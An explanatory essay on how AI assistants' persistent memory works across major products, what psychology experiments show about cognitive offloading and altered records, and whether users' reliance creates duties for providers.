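# What AI assistants owe users who rely on them as their memory

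## How does an AI assistant remember a user?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. All four now have some form of persistent memory, which means they keep information about a user and use it beyond a single conversation. People share appointments, medical details, travel plans and family history with them, sometimes on purpose ("remember that I'm allergic to penicillin") and often just by talking. The provider, the company that runs the assistant and stores this information, decides what the assistant keeps, when it uses a stored fact and which controls the user gets.

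Cognitive offloading means reducing the mental work of a task by using a physical action or an external tool, such as a written list. A user who tells an assistant about a dentist's appointment in order to stop thinking about it is also offloading, but unlike a paper list, the assistant's record can change without the user changing it.

What a provider owes to someone who does this depends a good deal on the machinery, because "remembering" covers several quite different operations.

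### Stored text, not learning

Each assistant is built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. The model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text the software gives it at that moment. Chatting with the model adds to the context but doesn't change the weights. Even within one conversation, the model can keep track of what was said only because the earlier messages are still in its context, and a new conversation starts without them.

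With persistent memory, the provider stores notes or transcripts and adds some of them to the context of a later conversation, where the model reads them along with the user's new question. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) showed that the first version of ChatGPT's memory was simple. He got ChatGPT to print the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, which described a tool named "bio". The model could send this tool a message with whatever it was to remember, and the text would appear in the model's context in future conversations.

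Providers may also use conversations to train later models, but this is separate from memory and has its own setting. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the company may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while "Improve the model for everyone" is on. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google is now separating the two in Gemini, with new settings that let users refuse training and still keep their past chats. Training is a poor substitute for memory because it mixes one person's messages with a very large amount of other text, and the resulting model comes out later and can't be relied on to recall a detail such as a dentist's appointment.

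### Writing, storing, retrieving, answering

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper on attacks against assistants with memory, write the whole cycle in two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the memory bank, everything the system has stored about the user so far. U is what the user sends in the present conversation, which includes a message and any document or web page that comes with it. W is the writing mechanism, which takes the new input and the existing bank and produces new entries, or none. The sign ∪ means "together with", so M′ is the old bank plus whatever W added. U′ is the user's input in some later conversation. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects the entries in M′ that are relevant to U′. G is the language model generating a response, and y is the response the user reads.

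Suppose a user mentions in May that they will travel to Singapore for work in July, and the assistant saves an entry about it. In June, in a new chat, the user asks what to pack for the work trip. A search of the saved entries finds the one about Singapore, the software gives it to the model along with the question, and the model suggests light clothes and an umbrella. If the user asks for help with a spreadsheet instead, the search should not return the Singapore entry.

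Products differ in how they write and retrieve memories. In some, the language model itself writes entries by calling a tool, as ChatGPT did with "bio". In others, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to store. Pulipaka and colleagues call this program an external memory manager and give Mem0 as an example. To retrieve memories, many assistants convert the question and each stored entry into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and fetch the closest matches. OpenAI states that ChatGPT looks for stored context only when it is likely to improve a response.

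G receives only what R returns, not the whole bank, so a fact can be stored and still be missing from the answer. The user sees only y and can't easily tell whether the assistant failed to store the fact, failed to find it, or found it and ignored it. The steps in both equations also happen only after the user sends U′. To remind someone of an appointment on the morning itself, the assistant needs an additional function that tracks the time, even if the date is already stored.

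The first equation is also simpler than most real products, because ∪ only adds entries. Under it, "going to Singapore in July" would still be in the bank in September, unchanged since May. A memory system also needs a way to rewrite or delete entries, and the kinds of memory differ in how they do this.

### One trip, three records

Take the Singapore trip again. The same remark can end up in a provider's systems in three forms.

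The chat history is the stored conversations themselves, which an assistant may search when it answers. It holds the user's own words and their context, such as the fact that the trip was for work and would end with a few free days. If the user wrote in another chat two weeks later that the dates had moved, the history holds that too, and a search may turn up either message or both.

A saved memory is a separate item, stored because the user asked for it or because the assistant judged it useful. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of such a request. For the trip, the item might read "User is traveling to Singapore in July". It is short and easy to inspect or delete, but it leaves out the free days. It also omits the year, so by the following spring it reads like a plan for the coming summer.

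A derived memory is a summary or inference that the system produces from past conversations and may later rewrite. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current system, gives the example of a trip to Singapore. Before July, the summary contains "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, the system changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", though the user typed neither sentence. For most trips the revision will be right, and it spares the user from having to correct an old note. But if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it in a chat, a system that relies on the date could make the same revision and record a trip that never happened.

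So a saved memory tends to go wrong because it stays the same when the facts change, while a derived memory can go wrong when the assistant updates it. Both lose the original words and their date, which the chat history keeps. To check either one, a user needs provenance, a record of which earlier messages a stored item or an answer came from.

### How ChatGPT went from notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI's first memory feature for ChatGPT was saved memories, which it began testing with a small portion of users in February 2024. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the test, gives the examples of a neighbourhood coffee shop owner, a kindergarten teacher who prefers 50-minute lessons, and a parent whose toddler loves jellyfish. OpenAI dates the feature's launch to April 2024, and it had reached free accounts by that September. ChatGPT also began to notify users when it updated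 a memory.

The system's weakness was in how it saved memories. It did so only during the conversation and needed a strong cue, such as the word "remember". OpenAI later compared using it to talking with someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else. The notes also went out of date. In one of the company's examples, a user who is back home in California asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT, relying on an outdated memory, recommends places in Singapore that serve at five in the morning.

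In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations generally and introduced the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that composes a memory from many of a user's chats without the user requesting it. OpenAI kept saved memories alongside dreaming because it did not consider dreaming good enough to work alone. That June, free users got a lighter version that gave them short-term continuity between chats, while paid Plus and Pro subscribers got longer-term continuity.

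The June 2026 system, Dreaming V3, builds the memory on this process. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users now see a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. Users can correct or add to the profile, but it is a summary and leaves things out. OpenAI released the system to paying users in the United States first and promised it to free accounts within weeks, after cutting the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth of what it had been. Until then, how well ChatGPT remembered users had depended partly on whether they paid.

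OpenAI tested the successive systems on three abilities, and The Decoder reports the results. When a prompt required a fact about the user, the model used it correctly 41.5 percent of the time in 2024, 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent with the new system. The success rate for respecting known preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. When the passage of time had changed the right answer, the success rate rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent.

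Despite this fast improvement, the answers were still wrong for about one factual prompt in six and one time-sensitive prompt in four. The tests are OpenAI's own and measure the memory that Plus and Pro subscribers get, so they are better evidence that memory is improving than of how often a given person's ChatGPT will make mistakes. The harm a mistake does also depends on what the user relied on ChatGPT to remember. Someone who gets a restaurant tip for the wrong city will notice at once, but someone who asks which tablets they told it they had stopped taking may not notice a wrong answer.

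Where the choice is available, OpenAI lets users switch between "improved memory" and the older list of saved memories. ChatGPT can also draw on files the user has uploaded, standing instructions about how to respond, and connected apps such as Gmail. Some answers include a "Sources" list that partly shows which past chats, memories or emails contributed to them. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, this list arrived with the model GPT-5.5 Instant.

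### Claude's topics

Anthropic has done nearly the opposite. Claude's earlier memory was derived from a user's conversations, as a single summary that the system refreshed every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the replacement, which stores memory as individual topics and writes them while the user is chatting. If the user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude has the new date in the next conversation, whereas the old system might have taken a day to update.

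Users can open, edit or delete each topic from a list in the settings. A correction to a topic applies to all later conversations. By the definitions above, a topic is a saved memory because it is a separate item, but it is also somewhat like a derived memory because Claude can evidently revise it as things change. Claude saves topics on its own initiative or when the user asks, and by default leaves out sensitive subjects such as health.

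On paid plans, Claude has a separate function for searching the chat history. When a user asks, for example, what they discussed about Singapore, Claude searches past conversations, adds the relevant passages to its context and answers from them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Users can see the search as a step in the conversation, and the answer links to the original chats. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, a workspace where users group related chats, so what someone writes in a project about a divorce stays out of a project about a job search.

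### Gemini and Copilot

Gemini's memory now works much like ChatGPT's. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a memory summary, which sorts what Gemini has stored under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Users can edit the entries and see a history of changes, which is useful because software rewrites the entries. The summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge found that it worked in a browser on a free account abroad. It requires two other settings to be on, Memory and Keep Activity, which stores chats. Google's help pages explain that users can also connect Google Photos, YouTube, Search and the Workspace apps, so Gemini may draw on an email about the Singapore trip even if the user never mentioned the trip in a chat.

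Microsoft says the version of its Copilot app released on 18 August 2026 has saved memories and a chat history, with separate controls for each. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, Microsoft also distinguishes details a user asked Copilot to remember from inferences Copilot has made from earlier chats. This is the distinction between saved and derived memory, though Microsoft uses different terms.

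The consumer app differs in that it can share information with other Microsoft products. A setting named "One shared experience" lets Copilot chats influence what the same person sees on the search engine Bing, the browser Edge and the news site MSN, and lets activity there influence Copilot's answers. A user who plans a holiday in Copilot may find travel articles on MSN. Copilot also shows ads to people without a Microsoft 365 subscription, and if they allow personalised ads, these may draw on chat history and saved memories.

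### Chats that leave no memory, and what happens by default

All these products routinely write to memory, so several offer a kind of chat that does not. These chats have similar names but work differently from one product to another.

In ChatGPT, a temporary chat never creates or updates memories, but the user can let it read existing ones. The user must choose before the conversation starts and cannot change the setting afterwards. In 2024 temporary chats did not use memory at all, so people who learned the feature then may misunderstand it now. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and can contribute to memory. ChatGPT also has locked chats, which can read regular memory, but new messages in them do not personalise other chats while the lock is on.

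Claude's incognito chats are not saved to its memory or the chat history, and later searches do not find them. Gemini's temporary chats stay out of its memory and are not used for training, according to heise online's *Google AI Gemini now automatically remembers past chatbot conversations*.

A company may still store a chat that its assistant keeps out of memory. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic retains incognito chats for at least 30 days, and the organisation's owners can export them. When a Gemini user turns history off, Google still keeps the chats for around two months, McNeal reports.

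Memory appears to be on by default in all four products for adults with personal accounts, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Anthropic states that memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts. Google turned on Gemini's automatic memory by default, and Keep Activity is also on by default for anyone aged 18 or over. OpenAI's announcements refer to users who have "opted out" of memory, which implies that it is on for the rest. A user forum's guide, *Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*, lists memory as on by default in the consumer Copilot, but the guide predates the August 2026 app.

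Workplace assistants differ in whether memory is on by default. Claude's memory is off on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on, while Microsoft 365 Copilot has personalisation on unless an administrator turns it off. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI disables improved memory by default and tells customers who enable it not to enter patients' protected health information while using it. Patients with personal accounts face no comparable restriction on entering their own diagnoses.

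## What does relying on an outside memory do to a person's own?

Someone who tells an assistant the name and dose of a new tablet no longer has to keep them in mind. This could have three effects. The person may remember those details less well than if they had never told the assistant, and psychologists have strong evidence that this happens with offloaded information. They may also have more attention left for other things, for which there is reasonable evidence. After years of doing this, they may become worse at remembering in general. The evidence for this lasting loss is much thinner, and it needs separate treatment because forgetting something one has written down doesn't show that one's memory has become worse overall.

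### The "Google effect"

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the best-known study of the subject in *Science* in 2011. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be saved recalled fewer of them afterwards. Sparrow and her colleagues also found that people could be better at remembering where a statement was saved than what it said.

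This became known as the "Google effect". The British Psychological Society cautioned that the study had not involved the internet, and that people might have behaved the same way with notebooks or with friends they had told. The results also did not show any irreversible change.

In 2018 five laboratories published repeats of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Eight of the repeats, including the one of Sparrow's work, found no significant evidence for the original result, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Sparrow's paper contained several experiments, but *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, by Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, repeated only the first experiment to report a significant effect in each paper. In Sparrow's, people answered easy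 or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. After hard questions, her participants had been slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", which she took as a sign that computers were on their minds. The replication did not find this delay.

Sparrow's participants had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for each word, while those in the replication kept the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues learned of this only afterwards, because Sparrow's team had not answered their requests for materials. They think the difference is unlikely to explain the conflicting results but can't rule it out. So there is now good reason to doubt that hard questions make people think of computers. The replication did not repeat the experiment with the typed statements, and the claim that people remember saved information less well now rests mostly on later work.

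### Forgetting what the file holds

Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, ran one such experiment twice, with 40 students each time. The students saw lists of words and typed them into a document. For the first two lists, they could use the document during the memory test, and they scored almost perfectly. The third list had 48 words, six from each of eight categories such as fruit. The researchers told half the students before this list began that they would not have the document at the test, and told the other half only when the test came.

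The students who had trusted the document recalled far fewer words. The gap was more than two standard deviations in both experiments, which is very large for psychology. When they only had to say whether a word had been on the list, they recognised 68 percent of the listed words, against 85 or 86 percent in the group that knew it wouldn't have the list later. They also mistook about twice as many new words for listed ones. Both groups had seen and typed the same list, so saving it can't explain the difference. The groups differed in whether they expected to have the list later.

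It was also unclear whether people keep the outline of what they have offloaded. Someone who loses a shopping list might still know that it was mostly vegetables. *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020) found that people who relied on a written list recalled fewer of its words, but more often falsely recalled a word that fitted the list. This suggests that they remembered the theme but lost the details. In Magen and Tomer-Offen's study, however, the trusting students remembered words from fewer categories and were less likely to recall words from the same category together, so they had lost some of the outline too.

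The lists may explain the difference. Lu's were short and each had one theme, while a list of 48 words in random order from eight categories has a weaker structure. A person's appointments, prescriptions and travel plans over a few months look more like the longer list. If so, someone who loses access to an assistant may forget the time of an appointment and also have trouble saying which week was busy or which doctor they were due to see.

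### Faster now, weaker later

People offload memory onto outside aids because it works. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured the benefit and the drawback in the same people. In three experiments with 172 students each, students copied an arrangement of pictures on a tablet. They could see the original or their copy only one at a time, but could switch between them as often as they liked. Someone who keeps looking back at the original is relying on the screen, while someone who looks once or twice has to remember more.

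In the first experiment, each pattern had 12 pictures, and half the students had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the original. The wait led them to open it less often, an average of 2.3 times per pattern, compared with 3.6 for students who did not have to wait. The students with no wait were faster, taking 49 seconds per pattern compared with 55 for the others, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. They also made no more errors. But in a surprise memory test afterward, they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

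In the second experiment, which used patterns of eight pictures, the researchers told half the students about the memory test in advance. These students looked back less often, worked more slowly and later placed about one more picture correctly than those who did not know.

The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers controlled the offloading directly. Half the students had to copy one picture at a time, so they looked at the original at least 12 times and never needed to hold more than one picture in mind. The rest could choose how many to copy at a time. Again, only some of the students knew a test was coming.

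| How students copied | Knew of the test | Pictures placed correctly later (of 12) | Seconds per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they chose | No | 4.7 | 43 |
| As they chose | Yes | 5.2 | 45 |
| One at a time | No | 1.8 | 35 |
| One at a time | Yes | 4.2 | 45 |

Maximum offloading reduced later memory by more than half among students who did not expect a test. Students who expected one avoided most of that loss, though they used the screen just as heavily. They still recognised somewhat fewer of the pictures than the students who copied as they chose. They also spent ten seconds longer on each pattern than the students who did not expect a test, so they lost the time that offloading would have saved.

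Offloading seems to leave people able to remember but removes the need to try, and most people then don't try. That is often sensible. For example, nobody needs to memorise the pictures in a pattern they have finished copying. It becomes a problem if the person later needs the information without the tool and had no reason to expect this.

### When a trusted reminder doesn't come

Keeping an appointment involves prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. There was some reason to think that offloading would harm this kind of memory less, since people tend to keep thinking about what they still intend to do. An earlier study by Dupre and others had found that people with reminders thought about their task just as often as people without them.

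Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, suspected that those participants had not had enough time to learn to trust the reminders. They had 320 students decide whether strings of letters were real words. The students also had to remember to respond to particular words. If DUNE came up, for example, they had to press the space bar and type its partner, MANOR. There were four such pairs in each of two rounds. One group never had reminders. The others saw the pairs at the top of the screen when they needed them in the first round. Before the second round, the researchers told some of these students that reminders would definitely appear again, and told others that the chance was 50 percent. About half of the students who were expecting reminders then got none.

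When the reminders appeared, students completed about 75 percent of the errands, whether or not they had been certain the reminders would come. Students without reminders completed 24 to 29 percent. When the reminders failed to appear, students who had been certain of them completed 15 percent, and students who had been told there was a 50 percent chance of reminders completed 21 percent.

For someone who has come to rely on reminders, losing them therefore means going from remembering three errands in four to about one in seven. It is less clear that this is worse than never having had reminders. People who lost their reminders remembered 15 percent of errands, against 29 percent for people who never had them, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Dupre and Ball also calculated a Bayes factor of 2.8, meaning the data were 2.8 times as likely if there was a real difference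 as if there was none. By convention, anything below 3 is equivocal, and they call the result suggestive.

Even if the difference is real, a rough calculation with these figures suggests that students are still better off with the reminders. If a reminder appears with probability r, a student who fully trusts it completes a share of 0.76r + 0.15(1 − r) of the errands, which exceeds 0.29 once r is above about 0.23. The reminders would have to fail more than three times in four before trusting them was worse than having none. But the calculation counts every errand equally. A user who relies on an assistant for forty trivial errands and one dose of insulin can complete more of them overall and still be worse off if the insulin is the one missed.

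The students who expected a 50 percent chance of getting reminders did about as well as the fully trusting ones when the reminders came. When no reminders came, they did not score reliably below students who had never had any. So moderate doubt does not seem to have reduced their accuracy, though it did take up some of their attention.

### Room for other things

While the students were waiting for the part of the task that contained their errands, Dupre and Ball occasionally interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. In the second round, students who were certain of their reminders were thinking about the errand at about 15 percent of these interruptions, compared with about 30 percent for those who had been told 50 percent and around 40 percent for those without reminders. Students who thought less about the errand mainly thought more about the word task, and did not daydream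 more. Each answer had to fall into one of three categories, so a drop in one meant a rise in another. The result therefore shows where the students' attention went, but not that they did better work with it.

Storm and Stone (2015) found a more tangible benefit in three experiments, which Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*. People studied a list of words in a file and then studied a second list. They remembered more of the second list if they believed that the computer had saved the first file and that they would have it at the test. Storm and Stone's explanation is that words a person is still trying to remember interfere with new ones, and saving the file lets the person stop trying.

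The benefit disappeared when participants had seen the saving process fail. This fits the reminder study, in which students who doubted the reminders kept the errand on their minds. People seem to get the relief only if they stop trying to remember, which also leaves them exposed when the tool fails. A provider can give users the relief without the exposure only by making failures rare.

People also do not always use the spare capacity. In the picture-copying experiments, students who chose to offload did not use their freed attention to learn the pictures better. Grinschgl and colleagues at first thought that people could not use this capacity to remember the pictures, but their third experiment showed that people could under some conditions.

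### Would people notice if the record changed?

A person who remembers less of what they stored is also less able to check it. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested this by secretly altering people's lists.

In the first of their three experiments, 72 students listened to lists of around 20 words and typed them into a file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. Afterwards they got the file back and wrote down the words they had heard, rating their confidence in each. In the first three rounds, the file was unchanged. In the fourth, a researcher added a word to the top or middle of the file while the student was counting.

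All 72 students wrote down the added word, but that alone doesn't prove much. 19 of them had zero confidence that they had heard it, and may have thought their job was to copy the file. The confidence ratings are better evidence. When the added word was in the middle of the list, average confidence was 79 percent, close to the 89 percent for words the students had really heard. When it was at the top, average confidence was 46 percent. The researchers then told the students that they might have added a word to the last list and asked which one it was. Only 28 percent identified the word when it was in the middle, and 53 percent when it was at the top.

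The other two experiments, with 40 and 120 students, added a test without the file, so the students had to rely on their own memory. In the second experiment, 60 percent said the added word had been on the list, close to the 66 percent for words that really had been. In the third, about half did, compared with 70 percent for words actually on the list. For new words that had never been in the file, the figure was 4 percent or less. The false entry had fooled students while they were looking at it, and many of them later remembered it as part of the list.

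Risko and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the problem in daily life, where people may not look at a note again for months. In the experiments, participants waited less than a minute. The researchers had also chosen words unrelated to the rest of the list, which should have made them stand out.

A warning helps a little. Pereira and colleagues repeated the procedure with 32 students, and 94 percent accepted the added word. The researchers then told the students they had added a word to their file, and did it again in the next round. This time, a minute or two after the warning, 72 percent accepted it. The students still accepted all the genuine words used for comparison, so the warning had not made them suspicious of everything. With so few students, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the high rate of acceptance agrees with the earlier experiments.

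This makes it doubtful that a settings page where users can read and correct the entries in an assistant's memory is enough to keep them accurate. Users can correct only what they recognise as wrong, and they may be inclined to believe the page about anything they stopped trying to remember because the assistant had it.

### How people decide what to offload

People are selective about what they offload. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, studied the part played by metamemory, a person's judgement of how good their own memory is. In the first of their four experiments, 27 people studied pairs of words, half with an obvious connection and half with none. After studying each pair, they could save it to the computer, up to a limit of half of each list. In the test they saw one word and had to supply the other. For half of the pairs they could pay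 for help, which gave them the first two letters of the answer if they had saved the pair.

A correct answer earned 20 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for help cost 3. Let p be the probability that someone recalls the word unaided, and h the amount by which they believe the hint raises it. The points they can expect are:

without help: 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20

with help: 20(p + h) − 20(1 − p − h) − 3 = 40(p + h) − 23

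Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 40h − 3, so asking for a hint raises the expected score when h is greater than 0.075. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a word should answer alone, because a hint can raise their chance of being right by at most 0.05. Someone who gives themselves a 30 percent chance, and thinks a hint would raise it to 70 percent, can expect to gain 13 points by asking.

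Participants tended to save the difficult pairs, and the less confident they were in their memory, the more likely they were to use what they had saved. In the best-fitting model that Hu and colleagues tested, people believed that hints helped more when their own memory was weaker.

Confidence is only part of the explanation. Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, point out that most of the evidence is correlational, and that when researchers changed people's confidence directly, offloading didn't always change with it. People also set more reminders than they need given how good their memory is. Paying them for good results reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it, so some of it probably comes from a wish to avoid effort.

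Meyerhoff and colleagues also asked whether some people tend to offload whatever the task. They gave 65 students the picture-copying task and a separate task in which students could set reminders for themselves, and repeated both a day later. Each student behaved consistently within a task, but how much they offloaded in one did not predict how much they offloaded in the other. The study could have missed a weak connection, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who lets an assistant keep their calendar has also stopped remembering birthdays or their medical history.

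### Is there a lasting loss of ability?

To show that outside memories make people's own memory worse in general, researchers would have to measure how well people remember unaided, have some of them rely on a tool for months or years while others do without, and then test everyone on new material that nobody had offloaded. The experiments above instead mostly tested memory for particular words or pictures that people had just handled, usually within an hour or so. People who scored poorly had not learned those items, but they may still have been able to.

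Some of the results suggest that people who relied on an outside memory could have remembered more if they had tried. Grinschgl's students who copied one picture at a time did much better on the test if they knew it was coming, which would be hard to explain if heavy offloading had damaged their ability to learn. After relying on their documents for two lists, Magen and Tomer-Offen's students recalled the next list much better if they were told they would not have the document for it. In both studies, people tried harder when they knew they would need their own memory.

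Grinschgl and colleagues also collected more direct evidence by measuring working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, between the copying task and the memory test. In the first experiment, the students who had offloaded more did no worse on either of two working memory tests, with Bayes factors above 5 in favour of no difference. The researchers included these tests mainly to check that the groups were comparable, but because the students took them after the copying, they are also a small check on whether offloading reduces capacity. A session of heavier offloading apparently doesn't, at least over 20 patterns, but this result can't tell us the effect of using an assistant for ten years.

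Research in other areas gives the concern some support. Grinschgl and colleagues cite studies of navigation aids and spatial memory, and one in which people who had interacted more with a problem-solving tool did worse in a later phase of the task. That last study is closer to a loss of ability because it concerns a skill rather than a single fact. Still, the participants may have failed to acquire the skill while the tool did part of the work, rather than lost one they already had. Only the loss of an existing ability would be the harm people fear for an adult who has managed their own appointments for decades, but not acquiring the ability could be just as serious for a teenager who has never managed without an assistant.

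So the experiments neither establish nor rule out a lasting loss. A provider has firmer grounds for planning around users who can't recall what they stored and can't tell when it has changed.

### From word lists to assistants

None of these experiments used an AI assistant. The participants were mostly students, the material was mostly words and pictures with no personal meaning, and the outside memory was a file or a line of text that the experimenters controlled. The comparison is also different for someone with a memory impairment, who may not remember the matter at all without an outside memory.

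The results probably carry over best when a user deliberately asks an assistant to remember something, which is close to typing a word into a file and expecting to have it later. The effect is less clear when an assistant saves things on its own. A user who doesn't know that it has stored a remark has no reason to make less effort to remember it. But a user who knows in general that the assistant remembers things may make less effort to remember anything they tell it, including what it doesn't keep. Claude's memory leaves out health by default, so a user who mentions a changed dose in passing and assumes Claude has saved it could end up with it in neither their own memory nor Claude's, unless they think to search the old chats.

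The researchers also told the students in the reminder study how reliable their reminders were supposed to be, whereas users of an assistant have to guess. On OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT scored about 83 percent for using a needed fact, which is between the two conditions in that study. But someone who has seen it get their diet and their children's names right for months may well treat its memory as certain.

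Users also have to think to ask, because a stored fact, unlike the on-screen reminders in that study, usually stays out of sight until they bring up the subject. Sparrow's finding that people remember where they put things is of limited help here, since knowing that everything is in ChatGPT doesn't tell them what to ask for. If people also lose some of the outline of what they have stored, as Magen and Tomer-Offen found, they may not realise that there was anything to look up.

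The differences between the experiments and an assistant's memory could make altered records easier or harder to notice. A false entry about one's own life should be easier to catch than a stray word in a list, and most people would notice an invented allergy or a trip they never took. Small details would be harder to catch, such as the month of a vaccination or which of two similar tablets caused a rash. In the experiments, the rest of the list stayed exactly as the student had typed it. A derived memory is in the software's words from the start, so unfamiliar wording doesn't help the user spot a mistake, whether it came from a bad summary or someone planted it.

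Assistants also change who decides what to store. Hu's participants saved the pairs they expected to forget, and they were good at picking them. An assistant that saves automatically chooses what seems useful for later answers, and it has little evidence of which facts the user finds hard to remember. It may store a user's preference for window seats, which they would never forget, and omit a reference number they will need later. The user can still ask it to save the number, but automatic saving gives them fewer occasions to think of asking.

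One finding should carry over fairly directly to AI assistants, because it concerns people more than the tool. Students who knew beforehand that they would not have their list made an effort to memorize it, and they remembered far more than students who found out at the test, when it was too late to try. If a provider plans to limit or remove a memory feature, or already excludes some subjects from it, users need to know this at the time they tell the assistant something, while they can still make an effort to remember it themselves.

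## Why would being relied on create obligations, and who owes them?

People rely on many things without anyone owing them anything. Someone who finds their way home by a neighbour's porch light has no grounds for complaint if the neighbour turns it off. The experiments on offloading explain how relying on an assistant can harm a person, but concluding that somebody else has a duty to prevent that harm requires a further argument.

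Reliance might create obligations for four main reasons. The record may be part of the user's mind. The provider may have invited the reliance. It may hold a position of trust, as a doctor or lawyer does. Its superior memory may also give it power over the user. These reasons support different duties and lead to different conclusions about whether a record should last.

### Otto's notebook

In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that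 Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the note guides his actions as her memory guides hers. Denying this only because the note is outside his head would assume that beliefs must be in the head, which is the point in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers briefly note at the end of "The Extended Mind" that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If an assistant's memory is like Otto's notebook, a provider that wipes it comes closer to causing amnesia than to losing a file.

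But not everything a person looks up is part of their mind. Clark and Chalmers listed four features that make Otto's case convincing: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary.

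Whether an assistant has the first feature depends on how often the user consults it. Someone who asks ChatGPT before every appointment and every dose of medicine relies on it as constantly as Otto relies on his notebook, while someone who asks it twice a month does not. Short interruptions don't matter much, since Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep.

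It is more doubtful that the user has easy access. Otto can read every page of his notebook, but an assistant's user usually sees only what the retrieval step finds. Clark and Chalmers thought a person could still hold a belief if access to it was slow or inefficient, but they were more reluctant to say so if the person had to struggle and got mixed results. An assistant that fails on one factual prompt in six, as ChatGPT did in OpenAI's tests, is somewhere near the boundary between these cases.

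Automatic endorsement causes a different problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but people should check what a language model tells them, so a model used properly is something they consult and not part of their minds. That is true of careful users, but Risko's students mostly accepted a word that a researcher had slipped into their file, and many people probably trust their assistants in the same way. If duties depended on automatic endorsement, a provider would, strangely, owe more to people who never check than to people who do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. Even people who don't automatically trust an extender can lose the ability it extends, become dependent on it or be manipulated through it.

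Past endorsement separates the kinds of memory most clearly. A user who says "Remember that I'm allergic to penicillin" has endorsed the saved memory, but has not endorsed a derived memory such as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had written in his notebook, and declined to give a general answer. Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, would drop the requirement that people record things themselves. They propose that external memory for personalised AI should include what the system works out about a person's beliefs and wishes, even from material such as years of continuous audio recordings. This may describe how these systems work, but it is a dangerous basis for duties, because a provider could then add to a person's memory by guessing.

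In *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, Piredda and Di Francesco (2020) explain another reason philosophers disagree about the requirement. Without it, the theory makes too much of the world part of the mind, a problem known as cognitive bloat. Otto, for example, would already believe every number he could look up in a reliable telephone directory. But the requirement also makes the theory stricter about notebooks than about brains, since people acquire many ordinary beliefs without consciously endorsing them. Piredda and Di Francesco reject the requirement but think it points towards the important fact that people have direct access to their own thoughts and act on them without asking whose they are. A user who reads an unfamiliar sentence in a memory summary doesn't have that direct access to it.

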